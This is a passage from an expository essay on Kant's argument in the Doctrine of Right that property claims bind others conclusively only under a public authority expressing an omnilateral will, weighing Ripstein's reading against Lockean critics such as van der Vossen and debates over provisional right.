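# The unilateral will and the public will: Kant's argument that rights require a public authority

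## Freedom, rights and the state of nature in Kant

Political authority is a government's standing to make rules for people, settle their disputes and use force against anyone who disobeys. Ordinary people exercise it. A tax inspector can take money from a stranger's bank account, a judge can order a family out of a house, and a police officer can carry out the order. A neighbour who did any of this on his own initiative would be a thief or a trespasser, even if he were the better judge of the case. A theory of political authority therefore has to explain the difference by more than the personal qualities of officeholders.

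In *The Science of Right* (1797), now usually called the Doctrine of Right, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant based his argument for public authority on what people need in order to have property and contracts. Somebody who claims a field tells everyone else to keep off it, and Kant held that no private person can bind others in this way by his own choice. Yet he also held that people must be able to own things. To reconcile these claims, he argued that rights to external things can hold conclusively only under a public authority that makes and applies law in the name of everyone subject to it.

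### The book and its subject

The Doctrine of Right came out in January 1797, according to Paul Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* gives February. Its companion, the Doctrine of Virtue, followed in August, and the two together make up *The Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant knew the material well by then. He had lectured on natural right a dozen times from a textbook by the Göttingen professor Gottfried Achenwall, and he took over much of its vocabulary. (Numbers such as 6:230 give the volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German text of Kant's works.)

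The German word *Recht* has no good English equivalent. Guyer rejects "law" because Kant has another word for that and because a state can have laws that are not right. He rejects "justice" because it may include more than courts can properly enforce. He chooses "Right" with a capital letter, meaning all the obligations that others may enforce by coercion. He also considers Right part of morality, whereas several recent commentators think Kant made it independent of morality. This disagreement is mainly about the source of Right's authority and seems not to affect Kant's criterion of enforceability.

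Kant divides right into private and public right (6:242). Private right covers what people can claim from one another even if no legislature has announced any rules, in matters such as property, contracts and household relations. Public right consists of the laws that must be publicly announced to bring about a civil condition (6:311), which is a condition under public law with a legislature, an executive and courts. Kant says that the two have the same matter, so they contain the same duties, and that public laws concern the form in which people live together (6:306). On this view, a legislature takes an existing idea of mine and yours and gives it a form that people can rely on and use to settle disputes.

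### Freedom as independence

Kant holds that every person has one innate right, the right to external freedom. He defines this freedom as independence from another person's constraining choice, so far as it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law (6:237). It is external because it concerns how people stand to one another, unlike freedom of the will, which concerns how a person governs his own motives.

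Arthur Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* illustrates the idea with a slave who has a kind master. Although the master leaves him a wide range of things to do, the slave is just as unfree, because all his choices remain at the master's discretion. A lack of options does not make someone unfree in this sense. If a baker sells the last loaf to someone else, the next customer goes home without bread, but nobody has decided for him what to do with anything that was his. Anyone who thinks that poverty in itself makes people unfree will find this notion of freedom too narrow. But it captures the kind of wrong Kant is concerned with, which only a person can do to another.

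On Kant's account, innate right already includes several entitlements (6:237–238). Nobody can be bound by others to more than he could equally bind them to. Each person is his own master, and each is beyond reproach until he does something that affects the rights of others. He may also do to others whatever leaves their belongings and rights untouched, which includes telling them things that may be false, since it is up to them whether to believe him. Kant treats these as one right under different descriptions, and lists them separately so that, in a dispute, someone who denies an alleged obligation can appeal to his innate freedom. It seems to follow that the claimant has to show where the obligation came from, which matters a good deal when the claim is to a field or a house.

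The universal principle of right turns the definition of freedom into a test for actions. An action is right if it, or the maxim behind it (the principle on which the person acts), can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (6:230). The test takes no account of what other people wish for or need, which Kant leaves to benevolence, or of whether a merchant profits from the goods he buys. Motives are also irrelevant. A man who would gladly trample his neighbour's crops, and keeps off only because he fears the consequences, does the neighbour no wrong (6:231). The test does require the limits on choice to fall on everyone in the same way. Ripstein infers that "as few restrictions as possible" is no guide to what private people may do to one another, because whatever enlarges one person's freedom at another's expense shrinks the other's.

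### The title to coerce

Because Kant's doctrine of right starts from freedom, he has to explain when people may use force. He argues that coercion is consistent with freedom when it opposes a wrong (6:231). Whatever resists a hindrance to an effect promotes that effect. A wrong is a hindrance to freedom under universal laws. Coercion also hinders freedom, but coercion that opposes a wrong hinders a hindrance, so it agrees with freedom under universal laws. Kant concludes that the concept of a right includes an authorization to coerce. Suppose a man locks a stranger in a cellar. Someone who breaks the door open limits what the man can do, but takes nothing from him that he could claim under a law that holds for everyone.

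Kant gives the example of a debt. A creditor's right to payment means that he may compel the debtor to pay, and that this compulsion is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's (6:232). It does not mean that he can make the debtor feel the force of a duty. Ripstein points out that the creditor has a right to compel payment, not to punish nonpayment, and he thinks readers have badly misunderstood Kant by confusing the two. They assume John Stuart Mill's picture, in which theorists first work out what people ought to do and then ask whether threats are a fair and effective way to make them do it. The second step is hard to justify, since almost nobody believes that people may force one another to do everything they ought to do. On Ripstein's reading, Kant does not need this step, because coercion is any interference with a person's ability to set and pursue purposes with his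 own means. Taking someone's goods is therefore already coercive, even without a threat or penalty, and force that stops the taking protects a freedom the taker was about to infringe.

Force against a supposed thief hinders a hindrance only if the goods belong to the person calling for help, so the argument presupposes an answer to who has a right to what. That answer is often plain for injuries to the body but often disputed for land and goods. The paragraph also leaves open who may use the force. Read alone, it seems to allow a creditor to collect a debt himself, based on his own view of what the debtor owes.

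One of Kant's marginal cases, in the introduction, already suggests a link between the title to coerce and the possibility of a judgement. A servant has agreed to a yearly wage, and by the end of the year the coin has lost much of its value. Kant says the servant has a complaint in equity but no enforceable right to more, because the contract contains nothing from which a judge could fix the amount (6:234–235).

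### The apple in the hand and the apple on the table

Innate right protects a person's body and, through it, whatever he is holding. Kant uses an apple to show the limit of that protection (6:247–250). Someone who wrenches an apple from another person's hand interferes with that person, and so wrongs him even if nobody owns the apple. But if the holder leaves the apple on a table and goes into the next room, a visitor can eat it without touching him. The visitor wrongs the absent person only if that person has a connection with the apple that does not depend on holding it. This connection is what Kant means by having an external thing as one's own. He says I can call the apple mine only if I can claim to possess it even after I have put it down, wherever it is. The same is true of land. Dragging a sleeping traveller off a patch of ground wrongs him, but that does not make the ground his after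 he has left.

Kant extends the point to promises, where one person has a claim now to something another will do next month, and to members of a household, over whom he thought the head of the family had a special kind of right. Rights of these kinds are acquired rights, which, unlike innate right, some act has to establish. My right to my own person already means that nobody may snatch the apple from my hand. A right to the apple when it is on the table goes further, because it puts everyone else under an obligation they would not otherwise have had.

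Kant justifies such additions with the postulate that it must be possible for people to own any external object they are able to use (6:246). He defends it by supposing the opposite, a law under which usable things had to remain ownerless for good. Such a law would put those things beyond rightful use even where using them would conflict with nobody's freedom. People would be giving up the objects of their choice in the name of freedom without making anyone freer, and Kant regards this as a contradiction of external freedom with itself. A purely formal law, which concerns only whether choices are compatible, could not contain such a ban, because it does not depend on the particular qualities of things.

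The argument is weakest in the step from use to ownership. Things that nobody owns need not be off limits to everyone, since a rule could let anyone use whatever no one else is holding at the time. Under that rule people could still eat apples. A defender of Kant can reply that they could do little else, since a farmer who sowed in spring would have no claim to the crop in autumn. This shows that ownership is very useful, but it is harder to show that people would be less free without it. On Ripstein's account, a person is free when he alone decides how to use his means. Whether people without ownership would be less free then depends on what counts as their means, which is the point in dispute.

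Kant himself does not claim to offer a proof. He says that the postulate gives people an authorization which they could not get from the mere concept of right (6:247), and that nobody can directly demonstrate how it is possible to possess a thing without holding it; that possibility has to follow from the postulate (6:252). It seems fairest to treat ownership as a premise of the argument for public authority. Someone who rejects the premise could still argue for the state on other grounds. The premise is also less partisan than it may look, because it does not require private landowners. Kant accepts that the land of Mongolia should belong to the people as a whole, with each herdsman owning his baggage and his horse (§15).

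### The state of nature

Thomas Hobbes had described life without government as a war of all against all. Kant uses "state of nature" more technically, for a condition in which people may have private dealings and claims but no public law, judge or enforcement. They can hold goods, make contracts, marry and keep households, and there may be plenty of society (6:242, 6:306). Kant therefore contrasts the state of nature with the civil condition, not with society. Whatever people acquire in the state of nature is theirs only provisionally, until a public law confirms it.

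Kant's state of nature is a model rather than a stage in history. We construct it by removing the legislature, courts and police from a legal order and asking which claims remain and what standing they have. Kant writes that however well-disposed and law-abiding we imagine people to be, each will still do what seems right and good to him, without depending on anyone else's opinion (6:312). Two honest neighbours may disagree about a boundary even after both have looked carefully at the evidence. If one moves the fence, the other has to live by his neighbour's judgement, and moving it back only reverses their positions. Kant calls this a state without justice, rather than a state of injustice, because no competent judge exists to decide the case. Ripstein likewise says that without a state, arbitrary individual force prevails even if people act in good faith.

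One passage a few pages earlier fits this poorly. Kant says there that people can observe in themselves an inclination to play the master over others, and that nobody needs to wait for bitter experience before demanding security (6:307). That reasoning seems to rely partly on human failings. The version at 6:312 is stronger because it would apply even to people of perfect good will, and the argument is meant to hold for everyone.

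### Unilateral, bilateral and omnilateral will

In the honest neighbours' quarrel, one person's choice decides a matter for someone who had no part in the choice. Kant classifies acts of acquisition by whose wills they involve (6:260). A settler who fences off unowned land on his own initiative acts on a unilateral will. A man who sells his horse and the man who buys it form a bilateral will. An omnilateral will, which Kant also calls the general or common will, is the united will of everyone subject to a law. A statute that sets the rules for acquiring land throughout a country would express this will, provided that the legislature really acts for everyone.

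The buyer and the seller can bind each other because both have agreed. The buyer also expects strangers to leave the horse alone, but they have agreed to nothing, so the seller cannot give him a right against them. Kant accepts that neither one person's will nor a private agreement can place everyone under a new obligation, and that only an omnilateral will can (6:263). But the first owner of any piece of land cannot have bought it from anyone. He must have taken it by his own act alone, and Kant still thinks that others have to respect his claim to it.

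## How one person's choice could bind another

Ana comes across a field that nobody owns. She puts a fence round it, sows barley and goes home. Ben lives nearby and used to graze his goats there, but she did not ask him. If the field is now hers, Ben has a new duty to keep his goats off it, even when she is away, and she may use force to keep them off.

Ana's innate right already forbids Ben to push her aside while she is working in the field. But Ripstein, in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book *Force and Freedom* (2009), points out that a duty not to interfere with an act does not give the act any further effect on other people's rights. Ben can let Ana build her fence and still ask why he should respect it once she has gone.

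The duty that needs explaining is one that Ben owes to Ana, so it does not help to say that it comes from the field. Kant makes fun of the idea that ownership is a bond between a person and a thing, as though a guardian spirit went with the field and sent every intruder back to its owner (6:260). Things cannot have duties, and someone alone on the earth could own nothing, since there would be nobody else to exclude (6:261).

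### The argument in steps

Kant writes that anyone who declares an external thing to be his also declares that everyone else must leave it alone, an obligation they would not have without his act (6:255). Yet one person's will cannot serve as a coercive law for everyone, because that would infringe freedom under universal laws (6:256). Kant ties this closely to a point about guarantees, which belongs to the assurance problem. The argument below leaves out that point and adds numbers that Kant does not use.

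1. If Ana owns the field, Ben has a duty to keep off it even when she is not there.
2. Ben has this duty only because Ana, on her own initiative, enclosed the field (6:255).
3. Nobody can, by his own will alone, put others under a duty they would not otherwise have (6:256, 6:261, 6:263).
4. So Ana's will alone cannot make the field hers.
5. It must be possible for people to own usable things (6:246), and not every owner can have got his property from an earlier one (§15).
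6. So a first owner can bind others only if her act has the authority of a will that includes theirs, which is an omnilateral will (6:263).

The claim that nobody can bind others by his own will alone rests on each person's innate right to independence. If Ana could create duties for Ben whenever she liked, what he may do would depend on her choice. Giving Ben the same power over her would not make either of them independent, since each would still be subject to the other's choice. The further claim that such duties must come from an omnilateral will, the will of all, is less secure. Ruling out private wills, whether one person's or several people's, leads to that conclusion only if the duties have to come from somebody's will.

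Ripstein argues that the problem applies even more to people who regard property as a social convention, though they may think it does not concern them. If the rules of property are like the rules of a game, they bind only those who choose to play. If "society" chose them, we still need to know how society became entitled to decide how people may use things, which is Ana's case on a larger scale. Ben and his neighbours might simply accept her fence, and Kant allows that people in a state of nature can form associations and keep to their rules (6:306). But on Ripstein's reading, their acceptance depends on what they happen to want, and any of them may withdraw when that changes.

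### Taking, marking and appropriating

Kant nevertheless thinks that Ana can come to own the field, in three stages (6:258). First, she takes possession of it by bringing it under her control in space and time. She has to be the first to do so, because seizing a field that Ben already held would conflict with his freedom. Second, she gives a sign that the field is hers and that she means to keep others out. Both the fence and the barley serve as signs, but Kant denies that labour has any special power to create ownership. Working the land is one sign among many, and others take less effort (§15). He suspects that people think otherwise because they imagine the land as a person who could owe something to whoever had worked on it (§17).

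The last stage is appropriation, which Kant describes as the act of a general will, in Idea, giving an external law that binds everyone to agree with the owner's choice. ("Idea" is his term for a concept of reason that no experience can fully match.) Ben could see Ana take the field and fence it, but he could not see this stage, which requires nothing more from her. It consists in a law under which what she has already done counts as acquiring the field. Without such a law, she has built a fence but has not bound Ben to respect her choice.

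On Ripstein's account, acquisition is therefore a unilateral exercise of an omnilateral power. Ana alone decides whether to enclose a field, and which one, but the power to bind others by enclosing it comes from everyone, including Ben. Ripstein compares this with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called power-conferring rules, such as the rules for making a valid contract or will. Someone who signs a will is using a rule to change his legal situation, not obeying an order, and Hart remarked that such rules make private people into legislators on a small scale. Acquisition is even closer to legislation, because Ana changes Ben's situation as well as her own. Ripstein accordingly treats it as a special case of political authority, since an official who issues a regulation also binds people who had no part in the choice.

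The authorization has to cover a general way of acquiring things, not each acquisition. If Ana had to ask everyone her fence might affect, nobody could use anything without the consent of all the others, and Kant's postulate about ownership rules that out. Ripstein adds that somebody has to settle what counts as control. Holding an apple clearly does, but people can reasonably disagree about what it takes to control a piece of land, so the law must choose a standard and apply it to everyone alike. A public authority may also set land aside as a nature reserve or make owners register their claims, but it may not forbid acquisition altogether.

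Ana needs the public authority's authorization, but the authority could not rightly refuse authorization for every acquisition. A critic may ask what the authorization adds if reason already requires it.

### Changed circumstances and new duties

Ana's act would be less puzzling if people routinely put one another under new duties. A. John Simmons, an American philosopher who defends a Lockean view of property, thinks they do, and Ripstein quotes his examples at length. When a man makes a legal will, everyone has to respect its terms. When a player takes a public tennis court to practise his serve, others have to keep off. An inventor who gets to the patent office first stops his competitors from using the same invention. A collector buys the rare stamp others were saving up for, and somebody leads children on a nature walk along trails where other people go to be alone. Simmons sees little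 difference between these acts and the first appropriation of unowned goods.

Ripstein answers by distinguishing changes in other people's circumstances from changes in what they owe. A man who sits down on the grass makes that spot unavailable to everyone else, but only because their existing duty not to push people around now applies in a different place. Ana's claim to the field continues after she has left, so it changes what others owe.

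Acquiring the stamp and taking the nature walk change other people's circumstances without giving them new duties. The other collectors already had to leave the stamp alone when the previous owner had it. They can no longer hope to get it from that owner, but they can still make the new one an offer. The people on the trails have lost their quiet, but nobody has forbidden them anything.

The other examples do change what people may do, but Ripstein replies that they depend on public law. A legal will presupposes publicly established property in whatever the man leaves. On Ripstein's account, Kant adds that a public body must be entitled to keep others away from the goods between the man's death and the heir's acceptance. The tennis player may use the court but not build a house on it, and there are usually rules about how many games he can play in a row. These are rules for public property,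 which would not exist without a public authority. An inventor cannot acquire a right to stop others from making his invention by registering it with a neighbour, because the neighbour has no more power over them than the inventor has.

These answers defend Kant's position but add little support for it. Simmons could set his examples in the state of nature, for instance by imagining a dying man who names the person who is to have his tools. Ripstein would presumably reply that the tools must already have belonged to the man. He says that if a group could reserve a public space without any public authority, it would be a group taking first possession. The buyer of the stamp needs no new power over strangers because they already had a duty to leave it alone, but that duty must also have started with somebody's first acquisition.

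### Grotius, Pufendorf and Locke

The seventeenth-century jurists Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf had tried to explain first acquisition by consent. They started from an earth that belonged to everyone and an agreement, historical or hypothetical, to divide it. Pufendorf anticipated Kant's worry. Bas van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* (2015), quotes him as unable to see how a merely bodily act such as seizure could reduce other people's rights without their consent.

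Kant objects that common ownership of this kind could not have been original (6:251). People would have had to create it by a contract pooling what each already possessed, and there would have to be historical proof of that contract. Grotius and Pufendorf thus presuppose the ownership they set out to explain. People originally share much less. Everyone has a right to be wherever nature or chance has put him, and because the earth is a globe, people cannot avoid one another by spreading out forever (6:262). Kant calls this an original possession in common. It gives each person a right to be in some place that nobody else occupies, but it does not give people a joint title that they could divide.

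Even a real agreement would have bound only the people who made it. If Ben's great-grandparents had agreed that anyone may enclose unused land, that would not explain how they could place him under a duty before he was born. Locke had argued that a father's consent cannot subject his son to a government, and Ripstein uses the same argument against Grotius and Pufendorf. It is also not enough that Ben would have agreed if asked, because no private person may hold someone to a bargain they never made, even if it would have been sensible to make it.

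Ripstein reads Kant as arguing that a private claim can bind everyone only if a public authority authorizes it in everyone's name. On this reading, the general will is not the imaginary bargain it can look like, because the argument doesn't depend on people having agreed or on agreement being wise. This shows what a solution would have to be like, but as Ripstein himself says, showing that an omnilateral will is necessary does not explain how there can be one. Until Kant explains that, he has found a fault in the older theories without replacing them.

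John Locke did not require this agreement. If people had needed everyone's consent, he wrote, they would have starved despite the plenty around them. In his theory, people acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. If Ana leaves Ben ten other fields as green as hers, he loses very little. But Ripstein argues that a proviso of this sort does not explain how she could place him under a duty in the first place. Even a light duty needs a source, and it would not help if Ana's farming made bread cheaper for Ben, because others may not force him into an arrangement on the ground that it benefits him.

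### The objection that the duty is not new

Van der Vossen, a Lockean, accepts most of this. He agrees that the proviso cannot answer a worry about authority. He also agrees that moral equals have no power to create duties for one another, because anyone with that power would have the freedom of others at his mercy, even if they had the same power over him. But he disputes the claim that Ana's will creates Ben's duty.

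Van der Vossen begins with Andy, who used to shave his head and decides to let his hair grow. Beth now has a duty not to touch his hair, but no one would say that Andy has legislated for her. She already had a duty not to touch him without his permission, and he has changed a fact to which that duty applies. Van der Vossen calls this duty-alteration. In duty-activation, Andy withdraws a permission to touch him that he once gave Beth, which revives a duty she had anyway. Duty-creation would be a power to impose an entirely new requirement just because he wanted it, such as that Beth meet him for coffee tomorrow. Van der Vossen classes Simmons's examples of the legal will and the tennis court as alteration and activation, so he agrees with Ripstein that such examples do not show that people may create duties for each other.

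His proposal is that first acquisition is also a case of duty-alteration. Everyone, he argues, has a natural conditional right to own property, which is a right against all others that they respect him as the owner of whatever he properly appropriates. They have corresponding duties. Ben owed it to Ana to respect her acquisitions long before she saw the field. Much depends on where the condition goes, as two versions of Ben's duty make clear:

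- If Ana appropriates the field today, then Ben has a duty to respect it as hers tomorrow.
- Ben has a duty to respect the field as Ana's tomorrow on the condition that she appropriates it today.

On the version that starts with "if", Ben has no duty until Ana creates one by acting. On the other version he has a duty from the start, and the condition is part of what that duty requires. Ana's fence satisfies the condition, just as Andy's hair gives Beth's old duty something new to apply to. Van der Vossen infers that labour and other acts of acquisition need no moral force of their own. Kant's complaint that work on a piece of land cannot bind anybody is then true, but it is no objection to a Lockean, because the conditional right supplies all the justification.

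Van der Vossen takes up a logical difficulty in an appendix. Someone who must wear a helmet if he cycles does not always have a duty to wear one, even on a day when he cycles, because he could comply by getting off the bicycle. In the same way, it might not follow from Ben's conditional duty and Ana's fence that Ben has to keep off the field. Van der Vossen answers that the two parts of the duty concern different times. By tomorrow Ana will already have appropriated the field, and Ben cannot change the past, so he can then comply only by respecting the field as hers.

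So far this shows only that a conditional duty would avoid the problem. To show that people have such a duty, van der Vossen uses Joseph Raz's interest theory of rights, under which a person has a right if one of their interests is reason enough to hold others to a duty. People have an interest in controlling the things they need to live and carry out their projects, and in living in a society that has property and the prosperity that comes with it. A power to acquire property that each person can use alone serves these interests better than waiting for universal consent, which will never come, or for a legitimate state, which people in failed states do not have. If property required a legitimate state and such a state had to be democratic, the vast majority of people in history would have had no genuine property.

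Van der Vossen gives Ben some protection. An owner may not insist on his rights against people who have nothing, since otherwise the first comers could decide whether anyone else would ever own anything. Van der Vossen leaves open how much must remain for latecomers, and whether the chance to earn property by working or trading would be enough.

### How well the Kantian replies work

Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, denies that fencing a field is like growing hair. He argues that Beth was already forbidden to touch Andy's hair before Andy had any. She could not have touched it then, but the principle that people cannot have a duty to do the impossible rules out only a duty to touch the hair, and she could easily have obeyed a ban on touching it. Andy has therefore added nothing to the things that Beth may not do, whereas Ben was free to use the field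 before it was fenced and no longer is. Spafford concludes that Kantians should restate their premise to deny that people can unilaterally impose new requirements on others, even when no new general obligation underlies those requirements.

One might object that Andy's hair now fills a space through which Beth could once have moved her hand. Spafford answers that actions are different if they involve different physical things. Moving a hand through empty air was always allowed and has become impossible there, while brushing against Andy's hair was always forbidden. A Lockean might likewise say that Ben was always forbidden to walk on a field that Ana had appropriated. This reply works less well for the field, because Ben's walk while Ana is away involves the same body and the same ground as before. The apple in someone's hand differs from the apple on the table in the same way, and Spafford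 seems right that this difference separates the case of the hair from the case of the field.

His restated premise is more doubtful. When Andy withdraws his permission, he too forbids something that was allowed the day before, and nobody thinks he has put himself above Beth. Spafford could say that Beth got her permission from Andy, while Ben did not get his freedom to use the field from Ana. The premise would then be that nobody may, by himself, take away a freedom that others did not get from him. That is close to what Kant needs. But van der Vossen can reply that Ben's freedom to use the field was always conditional, lasting only until somebody appropriated it.

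Kantians do better to ask how much the conditional form can prove, since almost any claim to power can take that form. If everyone had a standing duty to obey whoever first declared himself king, the man who did so would merely be satisfying a condition. Van der Vossen admits that one could construct such a right but rejects it because everyone can own property at the same time, while not everyone can rule over everyone else. This reason is hard to reconcile with his view that a power over others is objectionable even if they have the same power in return. It also assumes that owning is very different from ruling, but Spafford (2023) argues in *Property and Legitimacy* that ownership is itself a form of legitimate authority. If so, people who think authority requires consent must say the same about property. This is especially difficult for Lockeans, because they base government on consent.

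The argument then depends on whether Ben has the conditional duty, and van der Vossen's evidence for that duty is that it serves important interests. Kant would reject this argument at the outset because he leaves other people's needs to benevolence. The two disagree about what rights are for, and Kant's account of acquisition does not settle that disagreement. Interests may also justify less than van der Vossen thinks. *A Minimalist Theory of Appropriation* (2022) argues that any natural right to appropriate would derive from a right to self-preservation, with strict limits on how much a person could take. Such a right might cover Ana's barley, but it is hard to see how it would cover a second field that she rented out.

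Kant and van der Vossen are closer than this makes them sound. Kant's postulate is a general rule, given by reason before any legislature exists, that lets people bind others by being the first to take possession of something (6:247). Both philosophers therefore think that Ana's act binds Ben only through a rule that already existed. They differ over whether private people can apply the rule to each other without a public authority. Van der Vossen says that a state could work out the conditions on acquisition but that people can in principle manage without one. A Kantian can answer that if Ana decides for both of them that a fence is enough, and that ten remaining fields are enough, Ben is again living under her choice. This is a good reply, but it relies on the indeterminacy of the rule and no longer on the fact that Ana has given Ben a duty.

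Van der Vossen also challenges Kantians. When armed men drive farmers off their land in a country without a working government, the farmers surely have a complaint about the land as well as the violence. Kant's answer is that they own the land provisionally. Van der Vossen says he is unsure how to understand such rights and presents a dilemma. If provisional rights put real duties on others, then people can create these duties on their own, as Lockeans have always said. If they do not, the men were obliged to respect only the farmers' persons and what the farmers were holding at the time.

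## What a claim is worth before there is a state

Van der Vossen could have built his dilemma from Kant's own sentences. Kant writes that nobody has to keep off what another person possesses unless that person assures him of the same restraint (6:307). Ana cannot give Ben this assurance without a public power to back it, so he may apparently drive his goats into her barley. But Kant had already said that a possessor who is ready to enter a civil condition may rightfully resist people who refuse to enter it and interfere with what he now possesses (6:257). He had also said that if it is possible to own external things, an owner must be permitted to force anyone who disputes his claim to join him in a civil constitution (6:256). So Ana seems to have no claim to Ben's restraint, but a claim strong enough to let her force him into a state.

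### What "provisional" means

A provisional right is an acquired right before a civil condition exists. It becomes conclusive when public law authorizes and enforces it and can settle disputes about it. Kant defines provisionally rightful possession as possession in anticipation of and preparation for a civil condition, which only a law of a common will can support (6:256–257). In the state of nature, Ana has physical possession of the field and a presumption that public lawgiving will one day make her possession rightful. Until then, Kant says, it counts "comparatively" as rightful.

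"Provisional" describes a right's relation to public law, not its duration. A tenant whose lease ends in June has a temporary right, but it is conclusive, because a court can say when it ends and protect him until then. Ana's right could stay provisional for centuries if nobody ever set up a court. In *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025) argue that Kant fails to show that anyone must found a state, but they also warn against confusing "provisional" with "temporary". They point out that Kant does not describe one set of property rights for the state of nature and another that replaces it, since the earlier set would have all the defects he complains of.

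A provisional right also differs from a weak one. A right of way across a farm may have to yield to a new railway, but a court can still say where the path runs and what its users are due. Ana's right may be weighty, but no one has the authority to say what it covers. A provisional right is still more than no right at all. Someone who seizes a field and never means to answer to a court might hold the same ground as Ana. Kant compares two such people and finds that the will of each is merely unilateral, with no lawful force over the other. But the one who is prepared for a civil condition has an advantage, because his possession is compatible with bringing that condition about (6:257).

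Innate right is not provisional in this sense. Ana did nothing to acquire it, and Ripstein adds in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that she cannot leave her body behind as she can leave her barley. If Ben grabs her, she may repel him without anyone's authorization. Her right is still imperfect in two ways. Each may honestly take the other for the attacker, and there is no judge to decide between them. If Ben injures her and goes home, she also cannot claim compensation, because she would need conclusive title to whatever he handed over.

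### When Ben brings his goats

Suppose Ben enters the field while Ana is hoeing it, and again a week later when she is away. The main readings of Kant differ over what she may do about it.

Ripstein gives Ana the weakest right. He takes a provisional property right to be a right to use force to keep others from a thing while one possesses it, but only when interfering with the thing also interferes with the person. Ben may not snatch the hoe or push Ana off the ground she is standing on. It seems to follow that he may graze his goats at the far end of the field while she watches, since he doesn't have to touch her to do so. Once she has left, he may use the whole field. If she comes back and drags him out, she is the aggressor, and he has a right to resist.

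Ripstein's reason is that rights must form a consistent system under universal law. If Ana may force Ben out and he may rightfully resist, neither has a title to coerce, so neither has a right, properly speaking. This closely fits the sentence about assurance at 6:307. It is harder to see what the provisional right adds, because innate right already protects Ana's person and whatever she is holding. Ripstein can answer that it adds the prospect of a conclusive right and the permission to force Ben into a condition that would make it conclusive. But Kant seems to give her more than that. He says that anyone who interferes with the first occupant's use of land injures the occupant (6:251), and that the authority to take possession of land extends as far as the occupant can defend it (6:265), which is further than he can reach. In his preparatory notes he writes that someone who disturbs such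 a possessor wrongs him, although the possessor does not yet have any property to infringe (23:228).

Martin Stone and Rafeeq Hasan argue in *What Is Provisional Right?* (2022) that the term "provisional right" marks a flaw in an action, that of acquiring something without public authorization, rather than a special kind of right. Kant explains the moral basis of public law in stages, and on their account provisional right moves the explanation from one stage to the next by showing that property cannot be understood as a private right alone. Ana would then have her innate right and a claim to the field that she could not complete by herself. Calling that claim provisional would give her no extra power over Ben, whether she is in the field or at her sister's.

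Tan (2025), in *What is Provisional Possession?*, objects that the rest of Kant's theory already makes plain that purely private property is impossible, so he would not need a separate concept to repeat it. This is a little unfair, since a step in an explanation can be useful without naming anything new. The bigger difficulty for Stone and Hasan is Kant's claim that people already have a duty, before there is a civil condition but with a view to it, to proceed according to the principle of external acquisition. He infers that the will has a capacity to bind everyone to recognize an act of taking possession as valid, even though the act is only unilateral (6:267).

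The political philosopher Anna Stilz finds four features in a provisional right, according to Slenzok and Trzcionka's summary of her 2014 account. It is a claim to a particular piece of land, it can give way to considerations of distributive justice, it puts duties on others now, and it obliges the claimant to work towards a rightful authority. On this account, Ben has to keep his goats out even while Ana is away, and she may presumably turn him out when she gets home. But if he has no other way to feed himself, her claim may have to yield. She also fails in her duty if she blocks the founding of a court that could hear his case.

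James Messina also holds, if Tan reports him correctly, that Ana's claim continues after she leaves. Messina argues that Kant's postulate about ownership already involves a general will, which gives the first taker some backing beyond her own say-so. He relies on a passage in which the possessor appeals to a general will that permits private possession (6:250). Tan replies that Kant is describing conclusive possession there, which nobody can have in a state of nature. But Kant says in the passage that the possessor resists interference with right (*iure*), though not by process of law (*de iure*), because there is no public law yet. That fits Messina's reading better than Tan's.

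The texts conflict less once we distinguish those who are willing to leave the state of nature from those who are not. Kant's claim that people who feud with each other do each other no wrong is about people who intend to remain in a lawless condition (6:307). The possessor who may resist with right is prepared to leave it, and his opponents refuse (6:257). Kant also says that the possessor loses the law's favour once the others are willing to establish a civil condition (6:267). These remarks suggest that what Ana may do depends less on where she is standing than on whether she and Ben are each willing to go to court. If she is willing and he rejects any common judge, she may keep him out. If he offers to submit the dispute to a judge, she has to stop using force. If they both refuse, she has no advantage over him. This is an inference, and the sentence about assurance still counts against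 it, because Ana's willingness to go to court does not guarantee Ben anything about how she will behave before there is one.

### What a permissive law permits

Kant attributes Ana's advantage to the favour of a permissive law (6:267). Scholars disagree about whether such a law tolerates a wrong or makes the act rightful, and the answer affects whether Ben has a grievance.

Brecher's *Kant on Permissive Law* sets out the two established views. Reinhard Brandt held that a permissive law provisionally permits something that remains prohibited as such. On this view, Ana's fence would wrong Ben, but he would have to put up with it so that legal institutions could come about. Joachim Hruschka held that the permissive law in the Doctrine of Right concerns morally indifferent acts and gives people a legal power, in this case the power to acquire things. Ripstein follows Hruschka.

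Brecher disagrees with both and takes his model from *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where Kant forbids states to acquire other states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. A state that has already acquired another this way must restore the other's freedom. It may wait if acting too early would defeat the purpose, but it may not delay forever. Brecher argues that the delay is allowed and does not breach the prohibition, because a law that both prohibited something and licensed breaches of the prohibition would contradict itself. A permissive law, on his view, is a prohibition that includes the conditions under which it does not apply. People in general may not bind others by their own will, but someone in the state of nature may do so by original acquisition, provided she acts in conformity with the Idea of the general will and is willing not to resist the founding of a state.

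Brecher and Hruschka disagree partly over two German words. In the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant asks whether permissive laws are needed, and says that, if they are, the authorization would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent action (6:223). Hruschka takes this to mean "not always", so that some indifferent actions would need a permissive law. Brecher takes it to mean "not in any case". Kant's reason is that an indifferent action would require no special law, which supports Brecher's reading. Still, Brecher agrees that permissive laws confer powers, and the two accounts have much the same result for Ben, who has no complaint about the fence provided that Ana meets the conditions.

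On Brandt's view, Ben has a complaint that he may not act on, and it is hard to see how the toleration of a wrong could give him a duty to the wrongdoer. Brecher's view more easily explains why Ana would lose her protection by obstructing a court, since she would no longer meet the terms of the exception. Permission to build a fence would not by itself oblige anyone to respect it, but the authorization Kant has in mind also lets the first possessor put others under an obligation (6:247).

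### Settlers and the land of hunters

Hunters and herders may leave most of their land empty for most of the year, whereas Ana is away for only a week. Kant discusses them twice, and his remarks are some of the best evidence that he thinks claims can bind outsiders without a common state.

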